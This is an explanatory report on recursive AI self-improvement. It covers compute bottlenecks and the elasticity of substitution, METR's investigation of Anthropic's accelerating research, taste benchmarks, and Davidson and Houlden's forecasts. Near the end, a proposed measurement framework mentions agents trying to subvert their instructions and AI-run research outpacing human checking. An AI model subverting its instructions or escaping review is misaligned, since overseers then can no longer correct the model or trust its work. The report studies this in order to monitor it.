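In this example, compute (K), labour (L) and output (Y) all start at 1, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

When σ is below 1, adding labour shrinks the L term towards zero, so Y approaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L), which has no ceiling.

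| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

The equal weights are also an assumption. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, the share Ho and Whitfill used, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops from 2 to 1.5.

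Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth model and assume that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is plausible, and the condition for it is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, which is how Ho and Whitfill got from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, an explosion is hardly possible in the long run, because research effort hits its ceiling and progress can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

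### Data from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to price changes. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If a company then uses ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses about three times as much, σ is 0.5, and if it uses a hundred times as much, σ is 2.

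They calculated σ with two definitions of the compute that research needs. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute would replace each other easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour can make up for a lack of such experiments.

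The answers differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in operations, this suggests that it can replace labor, since companies bought so much more of it as it became cheaper. Measured in large experiments, compute took a growing share even as it became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without those experiments.

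The data cannot settle which definition is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu set them at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. With that ratio fixed, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The first equation is also flawed, because if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed σ.

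Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year is far from one-third. It puts final training runs at about 10 per cent of research compute and experiments at the other 90. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

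The 90 per cent figure shows how much the companies value experiments. Running automated researchers would also take chips away from experiments.

### Davidson's reply

Sceptics at Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from studies of American factories and concluded that a software explosion would end before it improved efficiency tenfold. In a reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economic estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply that research could reach at most 2 to 100 times its current speed. Davidson doubts that the limit is below tenfold, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, think of better ideas and tune every part of the software. The tenfold figure comes from his own reasoning and conversations with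 AI researchers, and nobody has measured it.

He also doubts that factory data apply. The studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times.

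Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have become rarer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a strong argument against a strict limit. But the total compute available for experiments rose steeply over the same period, and it would not rise at all in an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips.

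Davidson settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1. He concludes that compute would hardly hold back the early part of an explosion, when AI labour is up to a thousand times the human contribution, but might stop it later. Even with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a tenfold gain in effort at σ = 0.83 and a 32-fold gain at σ = 1. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

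### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations do not work equally well in small and large models, which makes the dispute over large experiments matter more. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. Both follow a scaling law, but the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067. With these exponents, the transformer's compute advantage grows about sixfold each time its training compute rises a hundredfold.

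Other innovations, such as changes to the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), gave about the same small gain at every size. The gains also overlapped, so that in small models all the changes since the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the shift from LSTM to transformer accounted for 72 per cent of all the progress, on a logarithmic scale.

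The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the run. The study's latest revision puts the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold for the largest runs, or 2.1 times a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations the gain was only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. Both rates are a little lower than those Cunningham and colleagues cite from the same work. If 2.1 replaces the threefold rate in their calibration, r falls from 1 to 0.68, and progress would sustain itself only if each index point made research 23 per cent more productive, instead of 15 per cent.

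If shortages of chips, power or money stopped compute from growing, existing methods would no longer gain from ever larger training runs. New methods would also be harder to find, because an idea that works well at scale may look unremarkable in a small trial. A new design could still bring a large one-off gain on a fixed number of chips, as the transformer would have done for anyone still using LSTMs in 2023. A company could also make its largest run bigger by taking chips away from experiments. If final runs use 10 per cent of research compute, this could make them up to ten times larger, but only once, and the full increase would leave no chips for experiments.

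These results rest on a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest training runs of 2023 used about a million times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent wider or narrower, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The study's coverage also ends before reasoning models appeared, and it leaves out better data and reinforcement learning.

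The need to retrain models also slows the loop, by a factor of two to three in Davidson's estimate. Ord argues that it rules out growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, unless generation times shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be very fast. If each generation took 100 days and made algorithms four times as efficient, efficiency would rise about 160-fold in a year, compared with threefold in the usual estimate for recent years.

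### Choosing what to try

Poor judgement about which ideas to test wastes compute. AI researchers call this kind of judgement taste. If, for example, one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works but only one in twenty of a model's does, the model needs four times as many experiments for each success.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for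 guessing, and nearly all the models scored too close to chance to be distinguished from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the test can show that the models are well short of the researchers but cannot rank the models against each other. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about 4 correct choices in the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. People are not very reliable judges either, as researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. Companies that rely on human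 judgement are therefore using a noisy standard, and automated researchers might beat it without much difficulty once they had a better one to learn from.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judged ideas against the research that people went on to publish. It had six language models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and general methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that everyone else missed, but experts who reviewed the work without knowing who had written it rated these proposals as the weakest.

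In both tests the models judged ideas without trying them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that they will not need to judge so well, because they can try ideas and learn from the results. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his comparison with mathematics, where models progressed rapidly by combining persistence with "a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from lots of adjacent domains". Patel holds that a computer can check results in AI research, as it can in mathematics and programming contests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he concedes that current models' weak ability to learn makes them less productive at ordinary jobs, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

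His comparison works best when checking a result takes little computing power. A proof checker needs almost none, so a model can try thousands of proofs that fail. Testing whether a new network design works at full scale may take up a large part of a company's chips, so for that work the models would need the judgement that these studies found lacking.

### Friction in large teams of agents

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a rapid take-off. In a 2026 essay, he calls this *Lossy self-improvement* because more of the effort is wasted as companies add agents and compute. Similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people still have to direct them. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, Lambert writes, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day to assign.

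He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people still have to do a fixed share of the work, the whole can never go faster than 1 divided by that share, however quick the agents are:

maximum speed-up = 1 / share of the work left to people

If people still do a tenth of the work, the limit is tenfold. The law assumes that this share stays the same, but better models can take over more of it. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. Two doublings would then cut the share from 10 per cent to 4 and then to 1.6, raising the limit from tenfold to 25-fold and then to about 60-fold. His estimate comes from tasks with clear goals. If the remaining tenth consists of deciding what to work on, it may shrink much more slowly.

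Lambert also expects organisations to slow automated research slightly, because he doubts that managers will hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI systems without supervision. His later essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), weakens his point about directing agents. By September 2026, he was describing laboratories where thousands of agents work "fairly productively" at the same time.

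The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This is what one would expect if chips limited the number of experiments. Research may still have improved considerably, since the agents may have helped people choose better experiments or learn more from each one. Naam also finds that running more agents in parallel speeds up work but helps much less with solving harder problems, and that the gain on hard problems may level off completely. If it does, λ in the growth model would be close to zero for very large teams, and r would fall with it.

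OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, which many reports credit to a large swarm of agents, counts against the strongest version of Naam's claim. The model took 88 hours to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But nobody has published how a smaller team of the same agents would have done, so the proof does not show how much the swarm's size contributed.

### Growth spurts

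Acceleration may be temporary if AI can improve only some parts of model training. Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a growth spurt. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Many such gains could add up quickly, but only until the steps they speed up take almost no time.

Suppose that one step uses 90 per cent of the computation in a training run and that AI can improve only this step. How much the step matters to overall efficiency is simply its share of the computation, so every improvement makes the next one matter less. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration in this case is:

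direct loop + AI loop × share − (1 − share) > 1

The direct loop is the effect of existing methods on the next discovery, and the AI loop is the effect of more capable AI on research into the step. If their strengths are 0.5 and 1.2, the total at the start is 0.5 + 1.08 − 0.1 = 1.48, and progress accelerates until the step's share drops to 68 per cent. By then the step is about four times as efficient as at the start and the whole run about three times, which is still a large gain if it took only a few months.

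Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help least with new network designs, which are expensive to test. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a new network design was the largest source of past progress. If both are right, AI will speed up the kinds of research that have contributed less. One reply is that a company would soon move its agents from steps that no longer matter to whatever was slowing its research. Several spurts in a row could then look much like a sustained acceleration. This reply fails only if the agents cannot do the research on the remaining step or cannot get enough chips for it.

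### Faster algorithms without a faster economy

The loop may also speed up narrow capabilities, which are all it needs to keep going, while the broad ones that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues find that broad capabilities accelerate only if:

total strength of the loops + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capabilities when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, and the second term is how fast pass-through changes. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but pass-through falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The total is then 0.8, so broad capabilities would still improve, but more and more slowly. This could happen if a shortage of data from the wider world held them back.

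A narrow explosion would still matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to reach other work with checkable answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and it might later spread to harder-to-check work. But AI research may itself need some broad capabilities. If choosing research directions requires them, as the tests of taste suggest, a lag in these capabilities would weaken the loop as well as its effects on the economy.

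### How weak is the loop?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation put the loop's strength at 0.56, where 1 is needed, so it would have to be less than twice as strong. Their model gives a gap as large as Naam's under two cautious assumptions. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, the strength falls to 0.19, and the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger. If algorithms also improve by a factor of only 2.1 a year, the strength falls to 0.13, and the required increase rises to about 8 times.

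Naam says that he could be wrong, as many forecasters who underestimated AI have been, and he asks for better data. His estimate describes the loop as it was in 2026, and the loop could strengthen quickly if models took over the parts of research that people still do. He and Patel agree that AI will progress very fast compared with other technologies, but they disagree about whether better models can overcome the diminishing returns to compute, agents and ideas.

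Lambert and Patel disagree about which work that models already do is most like AI research. Lambert compares it to writing, where models have improved little beyond a certain level, partly because readers want different things. He thinks research will stall for a related reason, that its goal is too broad for any single score to measure. Patel compares it to mathematics, where models went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss, but, as Lambert points out, people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful.

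## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much today's models speed up the work of making better ones. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which METR investigated in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. This conclusion applies only to one company and to tasks with clear goals, and Anthropic has kept most of the supporting evidence secret.

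### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

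METR saw those models' scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. A model can help with research before the public knows it exists, so public launch dates alone give a late and incomplete record of progress.

Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The published part of their evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

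This interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The rise after late 2025 may also look larger than it is because Anthropic had a fairly slow period before then.

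When the calculation includes models from all developers, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case combining their scores with Anthropic's distorts the trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI alone raised the pace by about 70 per cent (80 per cent of a 90 per cent increase), or by about 30 per cent if the true overall increase is 40 per cent. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two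 to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. The omissions matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot compare it with the evidence that experiments and research taste hold progress back.

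### A speed-up just below two

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a more cautious figure in a risk report, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version that METR read gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

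METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's main conclusion that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when overall capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than extra compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.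 The company told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Plausible values for the speedup range from 1.3 to 3, so the data cannot settle whether it has reached 2.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several measures of how much work the company has handed to its models:

| Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
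| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Counts quantity, not value |
| Speed-up when a model optimises code that trains a small AI model | From 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026 | People fix the goal and the test in advance |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | From 26 to 76 per cent in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success |
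| Choosing a better next research step than a human researcher | From 51 to 64 per cent in five months | Only covers moments when the researcher had gone astray |

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. The company itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, that it still points to a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. A simple version of such an argument assumes that code and other work combine in the same way as labour and compute do when σ is 1. If coding took up a share s of a researcher's working time before AI, then:

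gain in output = 8ˢ

Output doubles if s is one third, but rises only 1.5-fold if s is one fifth and 2.8-fold if s is one half. The formula assumes each new line of code is as useful as the old ones. Anthropic reports that Claude also does jobs nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs, and these are probably worth less. If useful code rose only fourfold, output would rise 1.6-fold with s at one third.

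Anthropic's comparison of research decisions comes closest to testing research taste. Anthropic took 129 work sessions in which a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out badly, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, a score above 50 does not mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. The rise is more informative, though with 129 cases each figure could be off by about 8 points either way. These were also small decisions within a project, whereas the models that did badly on the TASTE test had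 to judge whole research proposals.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

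Anthropic considers the objection that humans still do the work that matters most, which is choosing what to study. It replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, find what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. This describes how most researchers spend their days, but it does not explain where progress comes from if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer produced most of the progress in the largest training runs up to 2023.

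OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its staff use. Tokens per researcher rose far faster than experiments per researcher, but token use can rise without any improvement in results. The number of experiments does not show whether the experiments got better.

### Surveys and controlled trials

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the same kinds of projects. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. By October, informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, averaged 12 times for the most capable internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

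*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a true fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its present situation no more and no less than having staff who had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic values the two equally.

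People are poor judges of their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The models of the time were far weaker, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

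METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more people, about 40 according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer models as speeding programmers up, but the measurements had become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to do this, so the trial would understate the benefit. Other programmers ran several agents on different tasks at once, which made it hard to define the time spent on any one task.

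Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on a survey of 16 employees because the company's models had reached the top of its automated tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, since the sample was small and the questions coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

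Other ways of measuring the speedup each have a flaw. METR has analysed 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but these can give only an upper limit on the gain, because people give the agent tasks that suit it. Benchmarks can also overstate the gain. METR found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified.

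The assessment of Anthropic instead measured the outcome, how quickly new models improve. But AI's share of that pace can only be guessed, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare it with. A trial can isolate AI's effect, but only on small tasks.

Making researchers 12 times as productive at desk work could speed up AI progress only about twofold, because their experiments would still be limited by the supply of chips. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, and can partly replace compute (σ = 1), the twelvefold gain raises total effort by 12 to the power of one third, or about 2.3-fold.

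### Telling a boost from a loop

A single boost to research productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI doubles research effort once and then helps no further, algorithmic efficiency eventually gains one extra doubling in the growth model with r = 1. That equals about seven and a half months of progress if efficiency normally triples every year. The company would end up that far ahead of its old schedule but gradually return to its old pace, because it would have used up the easier discoveries sooner.

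For the pace to stay at twice the old level, then, the contribution of AI has to keep growing, or other inputs have to grow faster. For the pace to keep rising by itself, the contribution has to grow faster still, which is the condition behind the threshold of about 15 per cent per index point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Suppose that a company's best model scored 150 in October 2025 and that the old pace was 10 points a year. After a year at 1.9 times that pace, the three possibilities look the same:

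| What happens | October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time boost, then the old pace | 150 | 169 | 179 |
| Lasting pace of 1.9 times the old one | 150 | 169 | 188 |
| Pace rises 1.9-fold again in the second year | 150 | 169 | 205 |

Scores from within the year give some early information. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The newer unreleased models do not fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that these models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. The scores do not yet show whether the pace has settled at a faster rate or is still rising.

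Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to past AI scores, some with a constant pace of improvement and others with a rising one, and compared how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it linked to the arrival of reasoning models. That acceleration came from a new training method, so acceleration alone does not show that AI is improving AI.

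Later measurements of the pace of progress therefore have to include staff and compute as well as scores. If the pace rises again in 2027 while Anthropic doubles its staff and triples its chips, the feedback loop might still be too weak to sustain itself. The evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if the pace rose faster than staff and compute can explain, across several generations of models and at more than one company. It would also help to know whether each new model raises research productivity by more than the last one did. METR saw some of the internal data needed for this, but the public did not.

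### Who gains from the claim

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that all the figures in *When AI builds itself* are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is learning to improve itself. Making that claim also commits Anthropic to little, since it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

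Anthropic also has a reason to report a low figure, because crossing the threshold in its own policy invites attention from regulators and critics. In August its public figure was lower than the one METR calculated from the company's private data. METR had little to gain from a high number, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Both METR's team and Greenblatt changed their minds after seeing the data, which makes them more credible than people whose business depends on the answer.

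This reply addresses METR's judgement but not Anthropic's control over what METR could examine or publish. Anthropic supplied the scores, could refuse requests and decided what to redact. There is no sign that Anthropic misled METR, but METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Measuring automation properly

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed a set of regular measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not the choice of research ideas, and do not show how much AI speeds up real projects.

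Companies could start by counting their researchers and recording how they divide compute and how staff spend their time. Another measure is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to equipment such as chips instead of people. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers. It can also rise because a company buys more chips for larger experiments, so records of staff time help show the cause. If staff spend fewer hours writing code and more checking agents' work, automation is the more likely explanation. Randomised comparisons of people with and without AI would be more convincing but take much more effort.

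The proposal also covers oversight, which measures of speed do not capture. AI-run research may get less checking than it needs, because agents can produce experiments and code faster than people can review them, and staff who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Companies could therefore record which important decisions they leave to AI, what permissions agents have, and how often agents try to subvert their instructions. If companies left more important decisions to AI while defects in its work also increased, that would be a warning, even if each figure alone seemed harmless. Companies could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up work on capabilities.

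Anthropic has since published its own estimate of how much of its research AI does. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the change over 12 months a paradigm shift. But the share of work AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research, because the work left to humans may still limit the pace.

For sensitive figures, the proposal suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Regulators could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted, without its rivals seeing it. But totals would hide differences between companies, and the difference between 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 across all developers is one of the main things outsiders still need to understand.

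## How fast and how far do forecasters expect progress to run?

METR's twofold speed-up applies to a company where people still choose the problems and check the results. If AI systems did all the research, the speed-up could be much larger. Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated this case for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They give about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce at least ten.

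### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company gets no new chips and never pauses to check that the work is safe or legal. A year of progress means about a tenfold increase in effective compute, the annual growth from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of that progress came from more compute and half from better software. Without new chips, three years of progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement at the 2020 to 2024 pace.

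Three inputs largely decide the outcome:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much more efficient training could still become. The range is 6 to 16 powers of ten.

Software has recently doubled about every three months, by their reckoning, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. To get the length of each later doubling, the program multiplies the one before by:

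2^(p(1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much extra AI labour speeds up progress. At its median of 0.3, twice the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if r is 0.6.

After each doubling, the program also lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 when software is one sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 powers of ten away, this happens after training efficiency has risen about 70-fold, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 3.6, progress keeps speeding up for more than 70 per cent of the way.

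Davidson and Houlden ran the program many times, drawing each input at random from its range. As a simple check on their results, the last column of this table gives the chance that the initial speed-up would be enough by itself if the pace never changed afterwards and software had no limit.

| Progress | Chance in the simulation | Chance from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
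| 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The two one-year forecasts are almost the same as the chances from the initial speed-up alone, because over a whole year the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel those in which it fades. Feedback matters much more for the short bursts, since few or no initial speed-ups in the range could produce them on their own.

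The forecast depends heavily on the range assumed for the initial speed-up, and there is little evidence for that range. Five researchers' guesses of how much such AI systems would speed up overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. A simple formula gives a 15-fold speed-up of software progress, by multiplying 2.8-fold from having 30 times as many researchers by 5.5-fold from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements, as Anthropic's may be doing now.

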